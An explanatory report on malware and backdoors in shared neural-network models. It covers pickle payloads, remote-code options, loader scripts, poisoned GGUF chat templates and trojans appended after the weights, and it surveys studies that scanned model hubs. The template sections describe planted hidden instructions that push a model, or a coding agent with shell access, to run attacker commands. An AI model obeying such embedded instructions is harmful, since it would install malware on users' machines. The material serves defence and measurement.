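# How many infected neural networks are in circulation, and what harm they can do

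## What is an infected neural network, and where do such models circulate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors in the output and shifts each weight slightly to reduce them. The developers then save the weights to a file. This file and a description of how the weights fit together make up what engineers call a model, and a copy of it behaves the same way on another computer. An infected model is a shared model that carries malicious code or instructions in its files, or one whose weights somebody has trained to misbehave in response to a secret signal.

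Model files are large. According to Hugging Face (2026), the American company that runs the biggest public site for sharing models, the median open model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights and the mean was 20.8 billion. At two bytes per weight, a common choice, those sizes come to roughly 0.8 and 42 gigabytes. The weights are numbers, and a person cannot tell by reading them what the network will do with a given input.

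Few people train a network from scratch when they can start from someone else's. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a study of malicious code on model-sharing sites, notes that reusing a model saves data collection, computing and time. *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (Tech.eu, 2026) cites a Mozilla survey in which 79% of developers use open models, though only 51% of those users get one into a finished product. Several developers have worked on many of these models in turn. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derived models, made from other models by further training, merging, compression or conversion, according to Hugging Face. Independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them compress or repackage what a large laboratory released, so people who run a well-known model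 at home have often downloaded it from someone they don't know.

### What comes in the download

A published model usually contains more than its weights. *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*, an Italian news article from IlSoftware.it, also lists configuration files, code, test results and a descriptive page called a model card. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that code became necessary as architectures changed. Early networks used standard layers, which a configuration file could describe in full. Current language models often have new parts, such as an unusual way of encoding word order, that only a program can specify. Without that program, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand.

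Model file formats differ in what they can store besides numbers. Zhao and colleagues examined 15 formats. Five belong to the family of pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code when a file is opened. Four more, from the TensorFlow and Keras toolkits, can run code under some conditions. The researchers judged the remaining six safe from code injection, including safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of them, and GGUF, a widely used format for running language models on personal computers.

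A GGUF file can be "safe from code injection" without being clean. The file stores metadata ahead of the model's weights, and the metadata include the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Loading the file does not by itself start an attacker's program, so the 2024 rating still holds for code injection. But in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports five GGUF models whose templates added hidden instructions to the conversation. Two of them also had a Windows program attached after the last block of weights. A definition of infection limited to code that runs on loading would leave out all five.

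### Where the models are

A model hub is a public site where people upload and download models. Each project has its own page, called a repository, which may hold many model files or none. On 6 July 2024, Zhao and colleagues listed the 15 most popular hubs. Hugging Face had 752,269 models, about 89% of all the models listed. The next largest, Spark NLP, a collection for language processing, had 41,346. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, more than four times the 2024 figure. This is consistent with the count on the site's *Models* page, which was 3,192,960 in late October.

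| Hub | Models, 6 July 2024 (Zhao and colleagues) | Repositories, study published 2026 (Siddiq and colleagues) | Repositories, 26 November 2026 (Düzgün) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 752,269 | 2,107,935 | 3,273,389 |
| Spark NLP | 41,346 | – | – |
| OpenCSG | 26,187 | 192,556 | – |
| Kaggle | 5,932 | – | – |
| ModelScope | 5,749 | 68,736 | – |
| OpenMMLab | 2,404 | 16 | – |
| PyTorch Hub | 52 | 26 | – |

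The middle column of repositories probably dates from the autumn of 2025, since the monthly series in the same study ends that September.

Adding the rows together would be a mistake. OpenCSG, a Chinese hub, introduced a feature in 2024 for copying outside repositories, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute its burst of growth that summer to bulk copying. An unknown part of its total therefore duplicates models from other hubs. The fall from 2,404 to 16 in the OpenMMLab row almost certainly reflects a change of unit, from models to repositories that each hold many models.

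Models also circulate on other platforms. The 2024 list gives totals for ModelScope (Alibaba's hub) and Kaggle (a site for data scientists). Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, has its own library of models and can also fetch GGUF files directly from Hugging Face. Civitai mostly serves people who generate images. Neither survey covers Ollama or Civitai, so there are no comparable totals for them. This gap matters for tracking infected models as well as for counting models overall. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that a copy of one of Düzgün's five models was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the originals.

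Companies keep private copies too. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology firm, mirrors Hugging Face inside its own network. The size of that mirror is public only because Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner there. It held 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, 179.4 terabytes in all. The researchers had collected records of 760,999 models and dropped those with restricted access. Of the models they kept, 133,058, nearly a fifth, were empty pages. How many other firms hold such mirrors, and whether they delete a model when Hugging Face does, is unknown.

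### Infection in the files and infection in the weights

In May 2026 a repository on Hugging Face copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word and reached the top of the site's trending list. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) traces the harm to a loader script that fetched a program for stealing browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The infection was in the repository's files, targeted the victim's computer, and did not depend on the model's weights.

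A backdoored model, also called a trojaned model, misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker training a network to read road signs could include training images of stop signs that have a small yellow sticker and are labelled as speed limits. The finished network would read ordinary signs correctly but read a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Its files would contain no malicious code. The attacker could publish it in the safetensors format and it would pass every format check, because the harmful part is stored as ordinary numbers, like the rest of the network.

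The two therefore need different detectors. A file scanner looks for malware signatures, risky function calls or text that should not be in a template. Siddiq and colleagues name four such tools that Hugging Face uses or that are widely used around it (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit), and say they look mainly for payloads inside saved model files. These checks do not apply to a trained-in trigger. To find one, a tester has to run the network on many inputs and watch for odd behaviour, or analyse its weights and internal activity for traces of a trigger. Either method takes far more work per model and gives a less certain answer.

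The remedies differ as well. Düzgün offers a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden bytes and the poisoned template but leaves the weights unchanged. This removes an infection in the file, but a backdoor in the weights would remain.

File infections differ from backdoors in that the harm lies in the file's contents, as data or code, and not in what the network has learned. Some cases are close to the border. One of the templates that Düzgün found has no harmful effect until the user types a certain phrase, and then it instructs any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. It has a trigger, as a backdoor does, but the trigger is a line of text in the metadata, which a file scanner can read, so it is a file infection. EvilModel, a 2021 laboratory demonstration that Düzgün cites, is also a file infection. It stored malware in the least significant bits of the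 weights, but nobody trained the network to do anything with the malware, and another program has to extract it.

The two kinds of infection should be counted separately. File scans cannot detect backdoors, so a clean scan is no evidence about them. A single model may also have both infections, and a combined total would count it twice.

### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a defined set of models that is infected at a stated time:

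prevalence = infected units in the set ÷ all units in the set, on a given date.

Counting the infected models in circulation requires defining each of those terms, starting with what qualifies as an infected model. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign in which attackers stored a malicious phone app in a Hugging Face repository. The app did damage, but it was not in a model, so a count of infected models should leave it out. The count should also leave out the nine malicious dataset scripts that Zhao and colleagues found alongside 91 malicious models. A repository that poses as a model but contains only a credential stealer and no weights is harder to classify. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports one from November 2026, which the security company JFrog had discovered. It counts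 as an infected repository, and people looking for a model may well download it, but strictly it contains no neural network.

The total also depends on whether one counts files, repositories, the accounts that uploaded them, or campaigns, meaning all the uploads that belong to one operation. JFrog found 13 repositories that belonged to a single campaign. Düzgün's five repositories came from two actors, and one account was responsible for 10 of the malicious models in the Ant Group mirror. Counting repositories helps estimate how likely a random page is to be malicious. Campaigns are a better measure of the number of attackers, because one person with a script can upload the same file to a hundred repositories.

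The infection rate depends just as much on which repositories the count is divided by. Five infected repositories among 3,273,389 is about 1 in 655,000. But Düzgün's five were all GGUF models, and Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories in the scan as 226,310, so the rate among those is about 1 in 45,000. The second rate is the relevant one for somebody who downloads only GGUF files. In the Ant Group mirror, 91 malicious models come to 1 in 7,800 of all repositories, or 1 in 6,300 excluding empty pages.

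The infection rate per download might be very different from the rate per repository. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads from January to August 2026, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Hugging Face's own March figure for that low-traffic group was only about half, so the two presumably count differently, but they agree that downloads are concentrated. A thousand infected models that almost nobody downloads would raise the rate per repository but barely change the rate per download, which a single infected model among the most downloaded could raise sharply.

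The number of infected models online can change within days. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the repositories in the JFrog case on 24 November 2026, the day the campaign started, so Düzgün's scan two days later could not have found any of them online. In the larger of Düzgün's two campaigns, the attacker uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with the Windows program already inside, but did not rewrite the chat templates to use it until the 26th. A scanner that checked only templates would have passed both models on the 25th. The 91 malicious models of 2024 are a cumulative total from three months of monitoring rather than a count for a single day, and their publication dates run from March 2022 to June 2024.

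### Four things a count can mean

Published numbers about dangerous models refer to at least four different things: models that could run code, flagged models, confirmed malicious models, and models shown to have done harm. The Ant Group study is useful because it gives the first three numbers for the same mirror.

Zhao and colleagues found 362,589 instances of pickle-based model formats, which can run code. These made up just over 55% of the format instances they counted, though the share of repositories may differ because a repository that offers its model in two formats is counted twice. Pickle is the ordinary way of saving a PyTorch model, and nearly all of these files are harmless, so the figure measures exposure rather than infection. Siddiq and colleagues also measured exposure and found that 36,697 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%, include custom code that can run when a user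 loads the model.

A flagged model is one that a scanner marks as suspicious, whether or not it is malicious. The filter for risky functions and operations produced 4,639 hits in the Ant Group mirror, 3,960 in model files and the rest in dataset scripts. About 91% of the hits were for one Python function, *getattr*, which fetches a named part of an object and has many harmless uses. The researchers examined what these calls fetched and found none that were malicious.

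Further automated analysis and manual review left 91 confirmed malicious models. Some of these are proofs of concept, harmless files that security researchers upload to show that an attack is possible or to test the hub's defences. The paper's figures for this one collection fall from 362,589 to 91, a factor of about 4,000, but the unit changes from format instances to hits to models, so both figures can be accurate.

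Harm is the hardest to establish. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article reports 2,428 downloads. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so at most that many users were affected. The number could be a good deal lower, since in the larger campaign the user still had to copy and run a command that the model printed. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, and The Hacker News reports a suspicion that somebody had inflated the figure to make the page look trustworthy. Evidence of harm therefore has to come from a victim's report or from the stolen data. The JFrog case is unusual because researchers could examine the stolen data, which the malware had sent back to Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup, they found the keys and database password of the AI agent that had built the malware and tested it on its own machine,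 but no sign of any real victim.

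## How can malware travel in a model file and start running?

An infected model can damage a computer only after the malware, or an instruction that fetches it, reaches the machine and a program or a person starts it. Some model formats can start it as soon as the file is opened. With others, it does nothing until the user runs a script, copies a command or lets an AI agent act alone. Estimates of harm have to account for this difference, because a hundred downloads could infect close to a hundred computers if the file runs code on opening, but may infect hardly any if the user has to take a further step.

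### Code that runs when the model loads

Pickle stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When Python opens the file, it follows these instructions, which can include making a container, putting numbers into it, looking up a function by name, and calling that function with given arguments. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for training neural networks, needs the function calls to turn raw bytes back into blocks of weights with the right shape. But a pickle file can call almost any function that Python can find on the computer, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker who adds one such call can run a command of their choosing as soon as somebody opens the file. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

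Zhao and colleagues include marshal, joblib, dill and cloudpickle in the pickle family. They trace the weakness to a conflict between flexibility and security, because a format that can rebuild any object can also rebuild a harmful one.

Attackers have used this route on Hugging Face. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* describes PyTorch models that the security company ReversingLabs found there in early 2025. Loading one opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

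Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has allowed files to call only a short list of functions unless the user turns the restriction off. Older installations remain exposed, as do programs that open pickle files by other means. Still, the 2024 count of pickle-based files in the Ant Group mirror overstates the risk to someone with current software.

Keras, a toolkit that assembles networks from ready-made layers, can also be exploited through its Lambda layer. This layer lets developers insert their own Python function, for example to rescale the numbers passing between two other layers. When a developer saves the network in Keras's older HDF5 format, the file stores a compiled copy of that function. A pickle attack usually calls a function already on the victim's machine, whereas a malicious Lambda layer contains its own code, which runs when a program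 rebuilds or uses the network. Keras's current file format has a safe mode that blocks such functions by default. TensorFlow, which many Keras models run on, also supports custom operators, pieces of code that carry out a step of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues consider these a smaller risk because the user has to load them explicitly.

Safetensors files avoid the problem by containing only weights and a list that describes them. The list comes first and gives the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. However, a model with an unusual architecture still needs code from elsewhere, usually from the same repository.

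### Code that sits beside the model

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs a repository's own code only if the user turns on an option called *trust_remote_code*. With the option on, the library downloads Python files from the repository and runs them with the user's permissions. Besides building a network, this code could read private files or install a program, even if the model's weights are in a clean safetensors file.

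The code can also change after a user has turned on the option. If the repository's owner replaces it, the next load may fetch the new version unless the user has specified a particular one. Attackers can replace the code too. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers using leaked access tokens to enter reputable accounts, and registering abandoned names that once belonged to respected organisations. In either case, a user with good reason to trust the name would run the attacker's code.

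Datasets had a similar weakness. Some need a script to convert their files into a usable form, and Zhao and colleagues report that in 2024 Hugging Face's loading function ran that script by default. Loading a dataset could therefore run an attacker's program. Hugging Face removed support for these scripts in version 4 of its datasets library, in 2025, so this attack now depends on outdated software.

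Other attackers skip the loading libraries and ask the user to run a program. According to The Hacker News, the repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026 told users to copy it and run one script on Windows or another on Linux and macOS, supposedly to install what the model needed. Real projects often give similar instructions. The script read a command from a public text-sharing page and executed it. That command fetched further programs, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain files and finally ran the credential stealer.

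Because the command was on an outside page, the attackers could change what victims received without touching the repository. A scanner would have found a suspicious script in the repository but not the stealer itself. Downloading the repository did no harm unless the victim then ran something from it. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the case, directs its advice in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) to people who did both.

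The Hacker News lists six more repositories with a similar loader, all from one account. The malicious code was in a Python script, so the format of the model made no difference. But five of the repositories had "GGUF" in their names, which might have reassured a user who had learned that GGUF files cannot run code.

### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A chat template joins the messages of a conversation into one text and adds markers that show who wrote each message. The markers differ between models, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* illustrates with two model families, and a model gives worse answers if the markers are wrong. Developers therefore ship the template with the weights, in a small separate file if the model is in the safetensors format.

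Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a language for generating text. They can contain conditions and loops, because a real template has to handle long conversations, tool use and optional settings. They can also insert text of their own. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues define a poisoned template by what it produces:

- If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the model reads a hidden instruction followed by the normal text.
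- If the message does not contain it, the model reads the normal text and nothing else.

A poisoned template produces exactly the same text as a clean one unless the trigger is present, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. When the trigger appears, the template puts the hidden instruction in the place reserved for the developer's directions, to which models give the most weight. The instruction does not appear in the user's chat window, and filters that check the user's messages miss it because the template adds it after they run.

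The attacker doesn't need access to the model's training and doesn't change the weights. Anyone can download a popular model, change a few lines of its template and upload the result under a new name. People who run models at home are used to downloading repackaged copies from strangers, so an unfamiliar name may not put them off. But most files reuse existing templates, which makes tampering easier to detect. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, so a reviewer could compare most files against a fairly short list of known templates.

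Their main result is that, across 18 models, a poisoned template that asked for plausible wrong answers cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present, with no measurable loss when it was absent. The models were following instructions, as they are trained to do. The result does not measure how often real users would type an attacker's trigger.

None of this requires a software flaw, though it is easy to confuse with a 2024 flaw in a Python package for running GGUF models. That package processed templates without isolating them from the rest of the computer, so a malicious template could execute commands directly. Isolation fixes that flaw but does not stop a template that merely inserts text, because every compliant program has to allow templates to insert text. Düzgün adds that the widely used C++ programs process templates in a restricted engine without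 Python, where attempts to reach the operating system fail.

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, a blog post by Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, compares GGUF to ".exe", the ending of Windows program files. The post is right that a GGUF file contains a program that runs at every reply, and that few users would think to read it. But the comparison goes too far, because a poisoned template can't act by itself as a Windows program can. It needs a model to follow it and then a person or an agent to carry out whatever the model proposes.

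Pillar Security (2025) informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, before announcing the technique that July. According to Pillar, neither classed it as a direct vulnerability of its platform, and both left users to check models themselves. Pillar also warned that a repository's web page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, so reading the template on the site is not enough. Both llama.cpp and Ollama let users supply a reviewed template when starting the model, which then replaces the embedded one.

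### Data after the last weight

A GGUF file contains a header, metadata, a table of tensors (the blocks of weights), some padding and the weights, in that order. Programs such as llama.cpp use the table to find the exact position of each block and ignore the rest of the file, so anybody can add bytes after the last block without changing how the model loads or answers. Düzgün notes that no program for running GGUF models warns about the extra bytes. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes, because the declared tensors must fill the file exactly.

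No program reads or runs bytes in that position, so an attacker needs a second step that copies them out of the file and starts them.

Data appended to a model file is easy to detect in principle. The file's expected length is the position where the weights start plus the end of the last tensor, measured from that point, and both numbers are in the header. If somebody appends 12 MB to a 4.5 GB model, the file grows by about a quarter of one percent, which no user would notice from the download size. A scanner can find the extra data by comparing the expected and actual lengths, without reading any weights.

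### Mir2k: planted first, armed later

In November 2026 an attacker using the account Mir2k combined the two GGUF methods. *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), from Local Model Watch, a Japanese site about locally run models, dates the account's creation to 22 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account opened 14 repositories that same day and left 12 of them empty. The empty ones had names like Qwen4-27B and DeepSeek-V4, and Local Model Watch suggests that the attacker planned to fill them when the real models came out. That can't explain all of them, because one was named after Llama 4 Scout, which Meta had released in April 2025.

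The other two repositories offered "uncensored" models, which somebody has altered to refuse fewer requests. These rarely come from the original developer, so people who look for them expect to download from strangers.

The reports give different upload dates. ThreatRoundup dates the repositories to 22 November and gives no separate date for the files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article, and Faisal both date the model files to 22 and 24 November. All three can be right if one repository stood empty for two days before its model was uploaded. The more important date is 26 November, when the attacker rewrote both chat templates, according to Düzgün's summary of the original investigation.

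Until then the templates were clean, but both files already contained the Windows program, a remote access trojan named ollie that lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. The program took up 11.47 MB, and Faisal reports that about 10.25 MB of this was a copy of Tor, software that hides where internet traffic comes from and goes to. One model held the program in its plain form, followed by about half a megabyte of filler. The other held a compressed copy, which lacked the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for in a Windows program.

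The new templates of 26 November added a message in French, hidden from the user, that instructed the model to begin every answer with one line for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. If the user copied and ran the line, it would extract the trojan from the model file on their disk and start it. The command did not need to download anything, so a firewall checking for suspicious downloads at that point would not have detected it.

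About nine hours after the first change, the attacker replaced the templates again. According to ThreatRoundup, the earlier command looked for the model in a fixed place in the Downloads folder, while the new one searched all of the user's folders for the largest GGUF file. The attacker had probably realised that many programs store models elsewhere. The new command would presumably still have failed for anyone who also kept a larger, clean model, because it would have read that file instead.

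The lure was crude, because even a user who asked for a soup recipe would have received an answer that started with a PowerShell line. It might have worked better on people who use a local model for programming and are used to copying commands from it. It is unknown how many of them ran the line.

Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the trojan without the trigger, and their copy stays that way until they or their software fetch the newer version. KIberblick advises teams to record the exact version and fingerprint of each model they have checked, and to check every update again. That would have kept out the armed template but would not have exposed the trojan, since a fingerprint proves only that a file has not changed. A team that approved the 25 November version would have gone on distributing a file with ollie inside.

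Almost everything public about the campaign comes from Düzgün's investigation, and Local Model Watch marked the story as unconfirmed because Hugging Face had not published its own account. The investigation has some outside support, since Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories from the two campaigns for breaking its content policy, and KIberblick confirmed on 29 November that they were offline. Local Model Watch also mentions traces of French in the model descriptions and the malware, but these are weak evidence of who was responsible because anyone can add French text.

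### timdedid: a template that instructs coding agents

The timdedid campaign hid no program in its files. Faisal dates its three repositories to 21 and 22 November, slightly earlier than Mir2k's, and says they were aimed at people who work in computer security. All three contained the same file, a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, although one repository was named as if it contained "qwen3.8".

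Its template inserted a fake system directive when the user's latest message contained the words "What is". The directive was text made to look like an order from the software running the model, and it was meant for coding agents, programs that let a language model use tools such as a command line. It instructed any agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script from the internet and run it in a hidden window.

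Here the agent runs the command itself, whereas the Mir2k attack needed the user to copy it. If the agent has permission to execute commands without asking, the user doesn't have to approve it either. A programmer could have set off the whole sequence by typing "What is wrong with this function?" In an ordinary chat window, the model has no tools, so the same question would have produced a strange answer at worst.

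It is uncertain whether the attack ever succeeded. It needed a model that followed the instructions, an agent that was allowed to run commands, and a Windows computer. Models with 1.7 billion weights are small for agent work and often handle tools badly, so the attack may have failed for many of its targets. Düzgün could not recover the remote script, so nobody outside the campaign can say what a victim would have installed.

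The trigger is an odd choice for an attack that was supposed to stay hidden. For Fogel and colleagues, one aim in choosing a trigger is that it be rare outside the target group, but "What is" must be one of the most common ways to begin a question. It would have gone off constantly, including during any casual test. The attacker apparently cared more about reaching many agents quickly than about staying unnoticed for long.

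### Malware stored in the weights

In EvilModel, the 2021 laboratory demonstration, Wang, Liu and Cui hid malware in the last digits of a network's weights. Networks usually store each weight with more precision than they need, so changing the last digits of a number like 0.4718263 hardly affects a calculation, and millions of such digits together can hold a whole program. The researchers fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image-recognition network, which reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. None of the antivirus engines they tried detected the malware.

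The method requires getting a separate extraction program onto the victim's computer, where the usual checks can detect it. An attacker who can manage that could often deliver the malware directly. Compression also removes most of the space for hiding malware. Many GGUF models store each weight in about four bits, instead of the usual sixteen or thirty-two, which leaves few unimportant digits to overwrite.

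No confirmed attack had used the method by the end of November 2026. Düzgün lists EvilModel among studies that worked only with test models, and the Mir2k trojan was stored after the weights in the file, not in them. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because Düzgün's scan read only the headers and ends of GGUF files and could not have found malware in the weights between them.

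### Which scans see which route

Scanning can mean at least three things. A header scan reads the beginning of each model file, which contains its metadata and list of tensors. A full-file scan reads every byte. A repository code scan reads the scripts and small text files stored alongside the model.

Ways of checking model files for malware differ enormously in the effort they take. The GGUF repositories on Hugging Face held 2.56 petabytes of weights in November 2026, according to Faisal, and moving that much data over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 24 days. Düzgün needed a small fraction of that effort to read only the headers and ends of the files. Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the site's documentation as cited by KIberblick. It would have skipped a model with nine billion weights, the size that one of the Mir2k repositories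 advertised, because such a model takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight. The timdedid model was probably small enough to be scanned, but it contained no program for a virus scanner to find.

A "yes" in the table means that the scan reads the part of the download containing the evidence, so a scanner designed to recognize that evidence could find it. A given tool may still miss it.

| Route | Formats affected | What the victim must do | Header scan | Full-file scan | Repository code scan |
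|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle instructions | Pickle, joblib, dill, cloudpickle; many PyTorch models | Open the file in software that does not restrict function calls | No | Yes | No |
| Keras Lambda layer | Mainly HDF5 | Load or run the network with safe mode off or absent | Partly: the network's description can show the layer | Yes | No |
| Custom repository code | Any, including safetensors | Set *trust_remote_code*, or use a program that sets it | No | No | Yes |
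| Dataset loading script | Datasets, not models | Load the dataset with an older library | No | No | Yes |
| Loader script | Any, or no model at all | Start the script | No | No | Yes for the script, no for programs it fetches later |
| Hidden instructions in a chat template | GGUF; safetensors and PyTorch models with a separate template file | Chat with the model, then run its command or let an agent do so | Yes for GGUF | Yes for GGUF, if the tool examines the template's text | Yes for separate template files |
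| Bytes after the last weight | GGUF | Run a command that extracts them | Yes, if the tool compares expected and actual length | Yes, though compression can disguise the content | No |
| Malware in the weights | Formats with spare precision | Run a separate extraction program | No | Rarely: the data look like ordinary weights | Only if the extraction program is in the repository |

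## How have academic studies searched model hubs, and what did they find?

Academic researchers have mostly looked for infected models in two ways. Some extract the code from the files and read it, which is practical for a whole hub but requires a rule for telling harmful code from ordinary code. Others load each model on an isolated computer and record what it does. Since 2024, searches of both kinds have each confirmed between 14 and 91 malicious models. Two more studies counted risky code and look-alike names but did not count infected models.

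### Reading the code without running it

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest search, scanning Ant Group's mirror of Hugging Face. Their program, MalHug, inspects models without loading them. A PyTorch model in a pickle-based format is usually a ZIP archive, so MalHug unpacks it, lists the pickle instructions in readable form and checks the six kinds that can fetch a function, call one or build an object. If it finds an unsafe instruction, it translates the instructions back into approximate Python source and extracts the suspicious part. For Keras models, it looks for Lambda layers and decompiles the function inside. For datasets, it extracts the loading script, which only 6,578 (3.7%) had.

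MalHug then compares the code with a list of risky functions, such as those that run text as code, start programs or open network connections. Most of this filter's hits were for the harmless *getattr*. Without *getattr*, the pickle-based models had only 78 hits. The study found 76 malicious pickle-based models, so almost every remaining hit seems to have been an attack or a demonstration, though one file can produce two hits. In Keras models, by contrast, 72 hits on Lambda layers, which have many legitimate uses, led to only 15 malicious models.

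MalHug next traces how data moves through the code. Reading the logged-in user's name is harmless, and so is contacting a web address, but a script that sends the name to the address is more worrying. MalHug therefore checks whether data from certain functions reaches certain others, with different pairs for different kinds of attack. This analysis only works for Python and treats an attacker's shell command as just a piece of text, so MalHug also matches the code against YARA rules, which are text and byte patterns that malware analysts use to recognise known threats. Finally, experienced researchers read the remaining code and separated attacks from proofs of concept.

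Of the 91 malicious models, 76 were pickle-based and 15 had Lambda layers. Common purposes of these models and the nine malicious dataset scripts included remote control, data theft and proof of concept. One script stole saved passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Another sent details of the computer and its running programs to an outside server.

It is not always clear whether a model is an attack or a test. The account that uploaded ten of the models had labelled them as research and warned people not to download them. But the models opened reverse shells to real outside addresses, in places including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, so anyone who ignored the warning would have given a stranger control of their computer, whatever the uploader intended.

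MalHug's count is a minimum for attacks and demonstrations combined. The researchers could not open about 55,000 models with restricted access, and they acknowledge that their list of risky functions may be incomplete. They found no code disguised to evade this kind of analysis, but MalHug could have missed such code. They also had no good collection of known malicious models to test MalHug on, so nobody knows what share it missed. MalHug did not examine the Python files that a repository supplies for building its model, or the chat templates in GGUF files.

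### Loading the model and recording what it does

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, loaded 12,973 models from Hugging Face inside a container, an isolated environment that protected their own machines. They recorded the Python function calls and system calls made during loading. A system call is a request to the operating system. Programs must make one to open a file, start another program or contact another computer, so these records show what code does to the computer however the code is written. The researchers then searched the records for a few suspicious actions: opening a network socket (one end of a connection), connecting it, starting a program, changing a file's permissions, or running text as code. One author examined every flagged file and a senior author revised the analysis.

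The tracer flagged 86 files, and 14 of them were malicious. The other 72 opened a socket to the computer's own address and closed it at once, probably to check that networking worked. Nine of the malicious files opened a reverse shell to an outside computer. The remaining five look like tests. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a taunt. Two of the browser files contained a comment from the uploader about being "extra sneaky".

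The nine reverse shells contained the same code with different addresses, and that code is almost line for line what Zhao and colleagues reproduce from one of the ten "research" models. The two searches took place within months of each other on the same hub, so they probably found some of the same files, and adding 14 to 91 would count those twice.

Casey and colleagues examined a random 383 models by hand, found nothing malicious and concluded that the tracer had missed nothing. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If 100 of the 12,973 files had been malicious, about one in twenty random samples of 383 would still have contained none of them.

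*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the tracer misses things. The researchers tested it on 59 pickle files known to attack the computer, and it missed 17. When they also counted files that only print a message or fail to run, it missed 38 of 80. They blame the tracer's short list of warning signs. For example, a payload can add the attacker's key to the list of keys a computer accepts just by writing to a file.

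Their own tool, RE-MOAT, takes the opposite approach. Loading a model is predictable, so the researchers listed what PyTorch and Keras normally do while loading one and treated any other action as suspicious. The full list, which also covers running models and TensorFlow, has only 27 distinct items. The researchers extracted 88,789 model files from Hugging Face repositories for PyTorch and Keras that were last updated in 2025, dropped 10,815 that needed extra software, and loaded the remaining 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious, with payloads ranging from simple operating-system commands to reverse shells.

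For these tests, the researchers turned off the protections built into PyTorch and Keras, because users sometimes do the same to get a model to load. The 23 files are therefore dangerous to somebody with old or unprotected software, but some may do nothing on an up-to-date installation. An attacker could have escaped the search by making a file depend on an unusual package, but the attack would then have worked only on computers with that package installed.

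The most recent search is Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026). They blame the 2024 tracer's false alarms on its lack of context, since a system call alone does not show whether the model, the loading software or the test environment made it. Their program, ModelShield, records when a loading function starts and follows its activity into any other processes it creates. It raises an alarm only for a harmful sequence of steps, such as reading a private key and then sending out roughly the same number of bytes. ModelShield also runs each model on made-up input, so it can catch a payload that waits until somebody uses the model.

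Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. They single out two as real malware, which suggests that most of the rest were tests or demonstrations. One opened a reverse shell and was online for three days and downloaded 108 times before ModelShield detected it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

All 41 were on Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the models. At the same rate, the researchers would have expected about 12 among their 30,000 models from ModelScope and four among 10,000 from Kaggle, but they found none. The difference may be real, since Hugging Face attracts most of the attackers and most of the security researchers who upload tests. But one person can upload many malicious models, so a few people's choice of hub could explain it.

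| Study | What the researchers searched | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 repositories in all formats, 2024 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 models, 2024 | 14 | 1 in 930 |
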